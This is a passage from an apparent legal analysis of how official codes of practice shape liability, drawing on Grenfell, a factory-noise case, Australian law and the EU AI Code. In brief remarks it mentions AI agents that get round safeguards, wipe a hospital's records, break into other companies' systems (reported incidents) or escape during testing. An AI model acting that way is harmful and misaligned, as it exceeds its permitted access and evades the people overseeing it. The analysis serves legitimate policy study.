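Wilfully failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme is a separate crime for banks. The Bank Secrecy Act requires the programme to include internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 in a case centred on this failure, as Slabe notes, and agreed to pay about $3 billion to the American authorities. According to prosecutors, the bank's automated system had left about 92% of its transactions by value unmonitored for six years, while managers held down spending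 on compliance. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts.

Unlike Slabe's proposed offence, this one requires the prosecution to prove a wilful failure. TD Bank's failures were large enough to recognise without a detailed code, so its plea gives little guidance on how to judge a company with a serious but imperfect system.

The Constitution also limits what a code could do in an American criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that a judge may not tell jurors to presume an element of the crime in a way that relieves the prosecution of proving it. A rule like section 17 would probably be invalid under that ruling. However, *Patterson v. New York* (1977) lets a legislature make the defendant prove a defence that does not negate an element of the crime. Congress would therefore have more freedom to give a code special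 weight in a developer's defence than in the prosecution's case.

### A bill that would make industry practice irrelevant

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposes making compliance with codes irrelevant to liability for catastrophic harm. Its July 2026 model bill for state legislatures would make developers liable for such harm however careful they had been. Tsalidis, in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, bases this on the traditional rule for abnormally dangerous activities, where liability applies "without regard to fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice". Those words appear in the bill's findings. Its operative clause does not mention industry practice but has the same effect because it imposes liability regardless of negligence.

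The bill would cover harm from a frontier model if the model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims could sue any developer that contributed to the model, including one that built an earlier version, for the whole loss. The developers could divide the cost among themselves according to each one's contribution to the harm. A developer could not reduce its share by showing that it had followed a code and the others had not. Companies that only used the model would be exempt, and developers could not shift liability to them by contract.

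Tsalidis's argument is strongest if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, as the bill's findings state. A code would then describe the best available precautions, but following it would not make the activity safe, and someone would still have to pay for any harm. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

This incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. A developer that would go bankrupt after a $50 billion disaster has no extra financial reason to prevent a $500 billion one. Nuclear power raises the same problem, and Congress capped operators' liability and tied it to the insurance available. The model bill does not cap liability or require insurance.

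Codes would still matter for smaller harms, because the bill leaves existing negligence and product liability claims in place. If an AI agent wiped one hospital's appointment records, the harm would probably fall below the bill's thresholds, and the hospital would have to sue for negligence. The jury would hear evidence of industry practice under the same rules as in the tug and sling cases.

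## What has gone wrong where an official code came to define adequate safety?

An official code can do harm even when the law gives it little force, because the people who use it may assume that following it is all they have to do. This happened with England's guidance on fire safety in buildings before the Grenfell Tower fire. A British limit on factory noise also stayed in use for nearly eighteen years, although the code that set it stated that the limit might not protect every worker.

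### Approved Document B and Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and climbed the cladding fitted in a recent refurbishment. Seventy-two people died. The cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a highly combustible plastic, between thin aluminium sheets.

The Building Regulations 2010 require in general terms that external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. Ministers can approve documents that give practical guidance on meeting the Regulations, and Approved Document B covers fire safety.

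Section 7 of the Building Act 1984 (*Part I Building Regulations*) gives these documents their evidential status. Failing to follow one does not in itself make anyone liable. But if someone is accused of breaching the Regulations, failing to comply with a document may count as "tending to establish liability", and proving compliance may count as "tending to negative liability". This goes further than the Highway Code rule, which covers only breaches, but it is well short of a safe harbour, because a jury could still convict an architect over a dangerous wall after being shown that it followed the document.

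The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, criticised the document's content. The document offered designers two routes for the walls of tall buildings. They could fire-test a large mock-up of the whole wall, or they could follow recommendations for each part of it. On the second route, the outer surface above 18 metres needed a Class 0 rating or a comparable European one, and the insulation had to be of "limited combustibility".

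The surface rating did not depend on what was inside the panel. Lawyers for bereaved families and residents argued that the plastic core counted as "filler material", which the guidance grouped with insulation. The Inquiry disagreed, reading "filler" in that context as material for closing gaps. On that reading, a panel with a Class 0 surface could have a polyethylene core and still follow the recommendations on surfaces and insulation. The Inquiry concluded that Class 0 had never been an appropriate standard for such panels.

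The document also depended on the assumption that a fire would rarely spread beyond the flat where it started, so other residents could safely stay put. This was reasonable for concrete towers until builders began wrapping them in combustible material, which gave fire a continuous path past every floor. Nobody amended the guidance to deal with this, and apart from the experts, none of the Inquiry's witnesses, including those from the responsible government department, seemed to have recognised the problem.

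After a 2009 fire killed six people at Lakanal House, a tower block in south London, a coroner recommended in March 2013 that the government review Approved Document B. The government still had not published a new edition when Grenfell Tower burned four years later.

Some industry guidance gave warnings that a designer who read only the official text, Approved Document B, would have missed. In 2013 the Building Research Establishment, which tests building materials, warned that panels with good surface ratings could spread flames up a building once they caught fire. In 2014 an alliance of building inspectors pointed out that a surface rating did not make a material non-combustible.

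According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, many construction professionals routinely regarded the guidance as "a definitive statement of the requirements". The Inquiry thought this was inevitable when guidance uses prescriptive language and does not clearly warn readers that following it may not be enough. Many professionals were uncomfortable with general requirements and wanted to be told what to do, and many lacked the competence to turn those requirements into choices of materials. Most witnesses who discussed the tower's design either thought it had followed the part-by-part recommendations or did not know which route it had taken.

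Grenfell was only partly a case of a building following a bad code. Most of its new insulation was combustible foam, which fell short of the guidance, so better compliance would have removed some of the danger. Still, the industry treated Approved Document B as the most it had to do, even though section 7 gave that attitude little support. Child-safety groups blame the safe harbour for the same problem with Ofcom's codes, but Approved Document B had no safe harbour.

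### Reform since the fire

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry called for the document to be completely overhauled and then reviewed at least every year. It wanted the guidance drafted cautiously, so that anyone who followed it could be highly confident of meeting the legal requirements, but also wanted a clear warning that compliance might still not be enough. These aims are in tension, because the safer the guidance becomes, the less reason readers have to take the warning seriously.

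Ministers moved one rule from the guidance into regulations, which since December 2018 have banned combustible materials in the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres. Designers can no longer argue that a combustible wall is equally safe. The government has also updated the guidance several times since 2017, and in December 2024 it put Approved Document B under continuous review.

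The main revision is still under way. The Building Safety Regulator's *Review of Approved Document B* (2026) opened a public consultation on 25 March 2026, with proposals on external walls, evacuation lifts and work on existing buildings. The government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) reports that more than 500 people and organisations had replied and that the regulator expected to make recommendations by March 2027. Nine years after the fire, the recommendation to put a clear warning in each section of the guidance was still in progress.

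Some of the proposals would make the text less prescriptive. The Building Safety Regulator wants to remove provisions on wall cavities that name specific materials, as part of a wider move towards guidance that states how a building must perform. Such guidance should date more slowly, since new products would not make it obsolete. But applying it requires the kind of judgement that the Inquiry found many professionals could not exercise, so its success will depend on whether the industry becomes more competent.

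### The 1972 noise code

Nobody misread the code in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*. The dispute was over how long employers could go on relying on it.

Mrs Baker started work at a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years the noise there was about 85 decibels over the working day, and she suffered slight hearing loss. The Department of Employment's 1972 code set a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day, about three times the sound energy of 85 decibels. The code stated that the limit was not guaranteed to remove all risk. It predated the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and had no special evidential status.

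The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) describes what happened next. In 1975 an official committee called 90 decibels "by no means ideal" but the most practicable standard, and wanted the government to reconsider it at regular intervals. By 1976, published tables allowed experts to estimate how many workers would lose hearing at levels below 90 decibels, but the British Standard that contained some of these figures referred readers back to the 1972 code for the maximum tolerable exposure. HSE proposed the 90-decibel limit again in 1981.

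The pressure to change came from Europe. The European Commission proposed an 85-decibel limit in 1982 and withdrew it in 1984 after industry objected. A weaker directive in 1986 required employers to make ear protection available above 85 decibels but required workers to wear it only above 90. The British regulations implementing it took effect on 1 January 1990.

The trial judge decided that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a government consultation made the new European rules widely known. He would have allowed employers two years from then to organise protection. The Court of Appeal held Mrs Baker's employer liable from much earlier, January 1978. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable, and the court thought that what is objectively safe does not change with time.

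The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three to two (UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011)). Lord Mance, in the majority, called the code "official and clear guidance" on which a reasonable employer could rely. Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. The court also overruled an earlier case that had supported the Court of Appeal's reading of the 1961 Act. According to Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*, employers and insurers welcomed the decision as common sense, but it was still unsatisfactory in some crucial areas.

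### When an employer may rely on an old code

The judges agreed on the general test for negligence, which comes from a 1968 case. An employer may follow a recognised practice that has operated for a long time without mishap, with three limits:

- It may not do so if common sense or newer knowledge shows the practice to be "clearly bad".
- It must keep reasonably up to date as knowledge develops.
- If it knows more than average about the risks, it may have to take more than average precautions.

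In a later case on industrial deafness, a judge added that courts should be slow to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow".

Since the code stated that there was a risk below 90 decibels, employers could not claim they were unaware of it. They won because official bodies and most experts still regarded the risk as acceptable. One engineer testified that he had advised on how to comply with the code, not on how to avoid foreseeable harm to the workforce. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court majority disagreed about whether official opinion defines what is safe, as well as about the science. If it does, officials' delay in changing a limit protects employers at their workers' expense.

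The limit on employers with greater knowledge caused the most difficulty. The trial judge held that two companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, understood the risks well enough by 1983 that they should have been protecting their workers from the start of 1985. He admitted that it was unattractive for companies with safety departments to be worse off than companies that "wallow in relative ignorance". Lord Mance thought the judge was wrong. In his view, the two companies had no fresh facts, only a stricter view of risks that everyone could read about, and the law should not penalise them for that. Lord Dyson disagreed, and Lord Mance had no majority on the point, so the 1985 date stood.

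This part of the case matters most for AI because a leading developer usually knows far more about its own models than the people who write any code. If its tests showed that an agent could get round a recommended safeguard, it would have fresh knowledge even on Lord Mance's narrower view, and could not rely on the code as a defence. But if it only worried more than its competitors about a published risk, the trial judge's approach could make it liable for doing too little about it despite that worry, which gives companies a reason not to investigate.

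### Fewer and shorter British codes

Other codes caused problems because they were numerous, long and hard to distinguish from ordinary advice. In March 2011 ministers asked Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, to look for ways to reduce the burden of safety regulation on business. His report that November, *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, examined about 200 regulations and 53 approved codes, and recommended that HSE review every code. The Law Society of Scotland's *Mending the safety net* also argued that the codes added complexity and paperwork that ended up defeating their purpose.

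The layout of the codes made their status easy to miss. HSE often prints the regulations, the approved code and ordinary guidance in one volume and distinguishes them by typeface. A manager who overlooks the difference in typeface can't tell which paragraphs trigger the presumption in section 17 and which are only suggestions.

HSE consulted on changes in 2012. According to Brightmine's *Health and Safety Executive consults on review of Approved Codes of Practice*, it proposed:

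- to replace its code on the general management of health and safety with more specific guidance
- to make minor changes or none to 15 other codes
- to limit codes to 32 pages, except in unusual cases.

HSE withdrew the general management code in 2013. It also merged two asbestos codes into one and combined five codes on explosive atmospheres. It kept the legionella code but cut it down, as described in the section on health and safety. The construction industry lost its code in 2015, when new regulations on managing building projects replaced those of 2007 and HSE issued only guidance to support them.

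Each withdrawal ended a code's special status in court. An employer accused of a poor general risk assessment, for example, no longer faces a presumption based on the management code. Withdrawal makes sense where a code was too general to show clearly whether someone had followed it, but the benefit is less clear where a code gave small firms a definite answer. The reviews aimed to reduce burdens on business, so a shorter list of codes is not in itself evidence that workplaces became safer.

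### Binding codes in Australia

Queensland took the opposite course after four people died on a ride at the Dreamworld theme park and two workers died at a Brisbane racecourse, all in October 2016. Australian states mostly share a model safety law, under which an approved code is evidence of what is known about a risk and what precautions are reasonably practicable. Since 1 July 2018, section 26A of Queensland's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 has also required businesses to comply with an approved code or manage the risk in another way that gives an equal or higher standard of safety. New South Wales amended its Act in 2025 to impose a similar duty from 1 July 2026.

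Suppose a builder in Brisbane digs a trench without the supports that the excavation code recommends. Under the model law, a prosecutor would use the code as evidence that supports were reasonably practicable, but under section 26A, the builder has broken the law unless its method was at least as safe as the code's, even if nobody was hurt.

This resembles section 17 of the British Act, but a British employer that departs from a code has to show that it met the underlying legal duty, whereas an Australian business in these two states has to match the code's standard. If the code demands more than the general duty, only the British employer can defend itself by showing that it met the duty. If the code is too weak, an Australian business that matches it satisfies section 26A, but the general duty to do what is reasonably practicable still applies.

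Making a code binding therefore helps with only some failures. Many British workers were still exposed to more than 90 decibels in the early 1980s, and a binding code could have protected them. It would not have helped Mrs Baker, whose factory was within the limit. It also would not have stopped a designer from choosing a Class 0 panel with a polyethylene core, because the official text allowed it.

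### Who revises a code, and how quickly

People with a stake in a code often influence its contents, because they also tend to have the expertise. According to the Court of Appeal in Mrs Baker's case, Courtaulds opposed the 1982 European proposal because of its cost, and did not argue that the risk was minimal. In 2014 the building inspectors' alliance suggested that a written study of existing test data could replace a new fire test on a wall. The 2015 version of its advice widened the range of people who could write such a study, without specifying their qualifications. The alliance represented people who would have to decide whether to accept these studies, including private inspectors who competed for work. That does not prove that self-interest shaped the advice, but it is a good reason to include outsiders when writing a code. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that advisers on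 the official guidance include people who had not served on similar bodies before, and the government now regards that recommendation as complete.

Slow revision would be a greater problem for AI than it was for cladding or noise. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a task as within reach if the system succeeds half the time. If that rate continued, task lengths would grow as follows while officials revised a code:

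| Period | Time | Growth in AI task length |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 public consultation on Approved Document B | 14 weeks | Nearly twofold |
| One cycle of the yearly revision that the Grenfell Tower Inquiry wanted | 12 months | About tenfold |
| From the start of that consultation to the date when the changes should take effect, 2 September 2029 | 41 months | More than 2,000-fold |

The last figure is only an illustration, since few trends continue at such a rate for years. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, and longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. But the yearly figure is realistic enough to matter. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, and a tenfold increase would take them to nearly seven working weeks. A rule on how often a person should check an agent's work might be sensible for the shorter tasks but useless for the longer ones. The EU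 Code's review cycle, which the next section covers, faces the same difficulty.

Faster revision also has drawbacks. The Building Safety Regulator chose the 2029 date partly to give builders time to adapt and to protect projects already in the planning system.

A code can instead specify where its advice stops applying. The Building Safety Regulator proposes this for tall timber buildings, whose structure can feed a fire. Designers should not use Approved Document B for buildings above a set height if the structure is combustible, and would have to justify fire safety in another way. An AI code could set a similar limit based on what a system can do. A developer whose model exceeded that limit could no longer point to the code as proof of reasonable precautions, even if officials had recently revised it.

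## What legal weight does the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice have?

The EU Code gives an AI developer a recognised way to show the European Commission that it has obeyed part of the EU AI Act, but the Commission can still decide that it has not. By contrast, Ofcom must accept that a technology firm following one of its codes has met the duties that code covers. The EU Code has no formal role in a criminal trial because the Act punishes developers of general-purpose AI models with administrative fines.

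### Three ways to show compliance

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53 of the Act, a company that puts its own model on the EU market (a "provider") must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties do not apply to open-source models.

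Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

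A provider can show that it has met the duties in either article in one of three ways:

1. It may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard is available.
2. It may comply with a harmonised standard. This gives it a presumption of conformity, so the Commission treats it as having met the duties that the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.
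3. If it does neither, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

Suppose a developer has to show that it protects its model from theft. If it met a relevant harmonised standard, the Commission would need evidence that the protection was inadequate. If it relied on the Code, it could present its adherence as evidence, and the Commission would decide whether that was enough. If it used neither, it would have to justify its own security measures.

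### The missing standards

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must also assess whether a standard is suitable, according to a recital to the Act (an introductory passage explaining the law's purpose). No harmonised standard for these models appears to exist yet.

Standards for high-risk AI systems are further along than those for general-purpose models, but they are late. In July 2026 the EU cited this delay as one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. General-purpose models change faster, so standards for them may be at least as hard to finish on time.

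Read literally, the Act would stop providers from relying on the Code as soon as any relevant standard was published, even one that covered only cybersecurity. A more sensible reading would let them keep relying on the Code for any points the standard does not cover, since the standard's presumption of conformity does not extend to those points.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Article 56 governs how codes are created. Its original version, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, allowed the Commission to approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under powers in EU legislation. The Act did not define general validity. The phrase might have meant only that authorities throughout the EU had to recognise the code, or it might have extended the code to companies that had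 not agreed to it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, removed this power from the Commission. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Recital 41 of the Omnibus explains that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary.

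The Omnibus also made the Commission responsible for assessing codes, a task previously shared by the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission does this "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion and must publish its assessment. Under recital 41, providers should be able to rely on a code that has passed this assessment.

Two parts of the old scheme remain. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 suggests that a favourable assessment is now enough, but a recital cannot change the wording of an article. Article 56(9) still lets the Commission replace a code with binding common rules for providers if the AI Office finds the code inadequate, although the Commission can no longer give an adequate code general validity.

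### Who wrote the Code and who assessed it

The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting of the Code. They wrote several drafts over about nine months, with comments from AI companies, civil society groups and other experts. The Commission published the final text in July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

AI companies could comment on the EU Code but did not lead the drafting, so they had less control over it than the financial industry has over British money-laundering guidance.

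On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. The AI Board also judged it adequate. The Commission acknowledged that the Code lacked formal key performance indicators, which Article 56 asks for "as appropriate", but considered its reporting commitments sufficient for now.

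One of the Code's objectives is to guide providers in demonstrating compliance with the AI Act, while recognising that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*). The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) that the Code is useful as best practice but does not provide legal certainty, because only the EU Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

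The experts who led the work on safety also warned that the Code might apply to the wrong companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written it for 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test, because a procedure designed for a few of the largest developers may be a poor measure of what a small developer should do.

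### What the Safety and Security chapter asks for

The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright deal with Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55 and contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments. Its core is a cycle that a provider goes through before it releases a model and again when the risks change materially:

1. The provider writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must reassess the framework at least once a year after the model's release.
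2. It identifies the risks that its model poses. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, modelling how harm could happen, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. For this it sets measurable risk tiers, based on what the model can do, and adds a safety margin.
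5. If the risks are not acceptable, it holds back, restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The safeguards can include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask for and releasing the model in stages. The provider must also protect the model from theft by outsiders and by its own staff. The chapter lists specific security measures but accepts alternatives that achieve the same objectives, an approach similar in spirit to section 17 of the British health and safety Act.

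The provider must explain its reasoning to the AI Office in a model report, normally by the time it releases the model. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
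|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and wiped its appointment records, the developer would probably have five days to report it, or two if the records could not be recovered and the hospital counted as critical infrastructure.

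The chapter's recitals state that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This partly addresses the concern, raised after *Skansen*, that companies facing prosecution will keep quiet about incidents. But a voluntary code cannot stop a national prosecutor from using the facts in the report.

### Measure 8.1 and the October 2026 report

Measure 8.1, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, combines a general requirement with a more specific way to satisfy it. A provider must assign four responsibilities:

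- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership.** The executives who run activities such as research and product development manage the risks that those activities create.
- **Support and monitoring.** Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks and assists them.
- **Assurance.** An internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the system is working.

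The last three closely resemble the "lines of defence" that banks use. The Measure "is presumed to be fulfilled" if a provider follows all four descriptions as appropriate for its risks, but it does not require this exact arrangement. Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler versions.

A developer that made its head of research its chief risk officer too would lose the presumption, which requires that the person who monitors risk not also run the activities that produce it. But the developer would not necessarily have broken the Measure. It could argue that it had defined responsibilities clearly in some other way, for example by giving an outside auditor unusually strong powers.

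The presumption is much weaker than the one that comes with a harmonised standard. It covers only one measure of the Code, and following the Code is only evidence of compliance with the Act. Article 55 does not mention risk committees or auditors, so to fine the developer for breaching it, the Commission would have to find that the developer had failed in a duty the article contains, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks.

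On 28 October 2026 the European Commission's digital department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this part of the Code. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where clarification is most needed. It uses the standard methods of EU legal interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also compares the Code with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist for providers.

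In the example of the head of research, these methods all lead to the conclusion that one person cannot do both jobs. The wording rules out the combination, the separate description of "ownership" would make little sense if the combination were allowed, and the purpose is to have someone check the people who profit from taking risks.

The status of the report is less clear. It is presented as research with recommendations, so not meeting an item on its checklist does not breach the Code or the Act. However, under its recitals, the chapter should be interpreted in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. If the AI Office began to treat the report as guidance, signatories would find it harder to ignore. British safety managers had a similar problem when HSE printed approved codes and ordinary advice in the same volume.

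### How much the Code leaves to providers

The incident-reporting deadlines are precise enough for anyone to check, but most of the chapter is not. It calls for "appropriate" safeguards and "state-of-the-art" testing, and each provider sets its own risk tiers, so two developers could both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office enforces the law using definitions that providers partly write themselves. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and in her view nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

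Her criticism is too broad for providers that follow the Code. They must describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk in their frameworks, and explain in the model report how they decided to go ahead. But they must give the full explanations only to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary, so the public and rival developers would struggle to compare their choices.

The Office also cannot easily tell which of two biological risk assessments is more reliable, because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, found these differences in how providers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It makes nine recommendations for more comprehensive and comparable assessments.

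The Code's flexibility does help it keep up with the technology. The AI Office expects to coordinate updates at least every two years, and the experts who led the drafting suggested a similar interval, with emergency updates in very rare cases. In November 2026, METR estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years, and a code that prescribed specific tests or safeguards would soon be out of date. The EU Code instead requires providers to keep their own frameworks at the state of the art, so its requirements can become stricter without an amendment.

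The disadvantage is that compliance is hard to judge. Leading developers disagree about methods, so "state of the art" has no agreed meaning, and the Commission would need expert evidence on what it required at the time. A jury would need the same evidence if a trial ever depended on whether a provider had complied with the Code.

### Fines, not criminal penalties

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, ignores a request for information, refuses access to a model or fails to take corrective measures. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

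When it sets a fine, the Commission must take into account commitments that the provider made in a code of practice. The Act does not specify whether these should lower or raise the fine. A company that kept most of its commitments would presumably argue for a reduction, while one that quietly broke a commitment might face a heavier fine than one that had made none. The rule affects only the amount of the fine. It resembles the American sentencing guidelines, under which a convicted company can receive a lower fine for having a good compliance programme.

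These fines are administrative. The Commission imposes them by decision, and the EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. They involve no jury or prison sentence. A company may still have some of the protections of a criminal defendant, because in 2011 the European Court of Human Rights treated a large Italian competition fine as criminal under the right to a fair trial.

Article 99 of the Act leaves member states to set penalties for breaches outside the rules on general-purpose models, and the Omnibus recognises that penalties for using banned AI practices may be criminal. The rules on general-purpose models don't provide for criminal penalties, so a developer's criminal liability would have to come from national law, as with Italy's new offence for high-risk systems.

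### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, restrict a model's availability and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, calls this the end of the grace period.

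The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the safety drafting had wanted an AI safety unit of 100 people. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but it doesn't set a number or override the normal budget process.

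The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that the Office expected companies to have signed the Code already or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. The Code therefore influences what the Office asks even of providers that never signed.

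Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the recipients (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

In October, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems, the Commission demanded answers from both developers about the risks of their models, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Days later, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) described an AI Office investigation into both companies, citing Euronews, and noted that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. Neither company appears to have been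 fined by early December.

Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The Code asks signatories to manage risks throughout development, including before release. If an agent running on an unreleased model escaped during testing, the provider could argue that the Act did not apply. If that argument succeeded, the provider could break the Code's commitments on testing without breaking the law.

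The Code also covers models but not the products that companies build with them. The Omnibus made the AI Office the main supervisor of many products that run on the provider's own model, such as a developer's own chatbot. A developer that followed the whole Safety and Security chapter would still need to check that its chatbot met the Act's rules for AI systems.

### Where the Code sits in the range of effects

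The first section set out six effects that a code can have, from ordinary evidence to a binding rule. When the Commission assesses a provider under the AI Act, the three ways of showing compliance compare with them as follows:

| What the provider uses | Result before the Commission | Closest effect |
|---|---|---|
| A harmonised standard | The provider has a presumption of conformity on the points covered | Compliance as obedience to the law, although the Commission can rebut the presumption |
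| The EU Code | The provider can rely on its adherence to demonstrate compliance | Evidence that tends to disprove liability |
| Its own methods | The provider must demonstrate that they are adequate | None, but the task resembles using an equivalence route |

The EU Code's position is the reverse of the Highway Code's in one respect, because the AI Act mainly deals with providers that follow the Code, not those that depart from it. Departing from the Code is not in itself a breach of the Act, but the provider must then show that what it did instead was adequate.

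When the Commission sets a fine, the Code works like evidence that the Commission must consider, much as a court must consider Treasury-approved guidance in a money-laundering trial.

In practice, the Code may protect providers better than its position in the table suggests. The Commission assessed the Code as adequate, so it would need a good reason to fine a company that had followed the Code fully and honestly. HSE's assurance to British employers carries similar practical weight, but other prosecutors can also bring health and safety cases, whereas only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. However, the Commission's assessment does not bind the EU Court of Justice, and the AI Act does not require a national criminal court to give the Code any weight.

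## Does it matter whether a developer signed the EU Code, signed part of it or refused?

Signing the EU Code changes how the European Commission supervises a developer. It would matter less in a criminal trial, because the jury would mainly consider what the developer did to prevent the harm. But a signature could count against a developer that fell short of the Code, since it suggests that the developer knew about a precaution and thought it was feasible.

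### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

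In April the European Commission listed 28 signatories to the Code. By September eight small firms had left the list and one had joined, and the Commission gave no reason. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can sign or withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite signatories to sign each updated version. A prosecutor who wanted to rely on a signature would therefore have to prove which version the company had signed and that it was still a signatory when the harm occurred.

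Signing the Code does not show that a company follows its safety procedures. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models, although others may adopt it voluntarily. The European Commission also describes a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere". Someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, must sign.

### Why xAI signed one chapter and Meta refused

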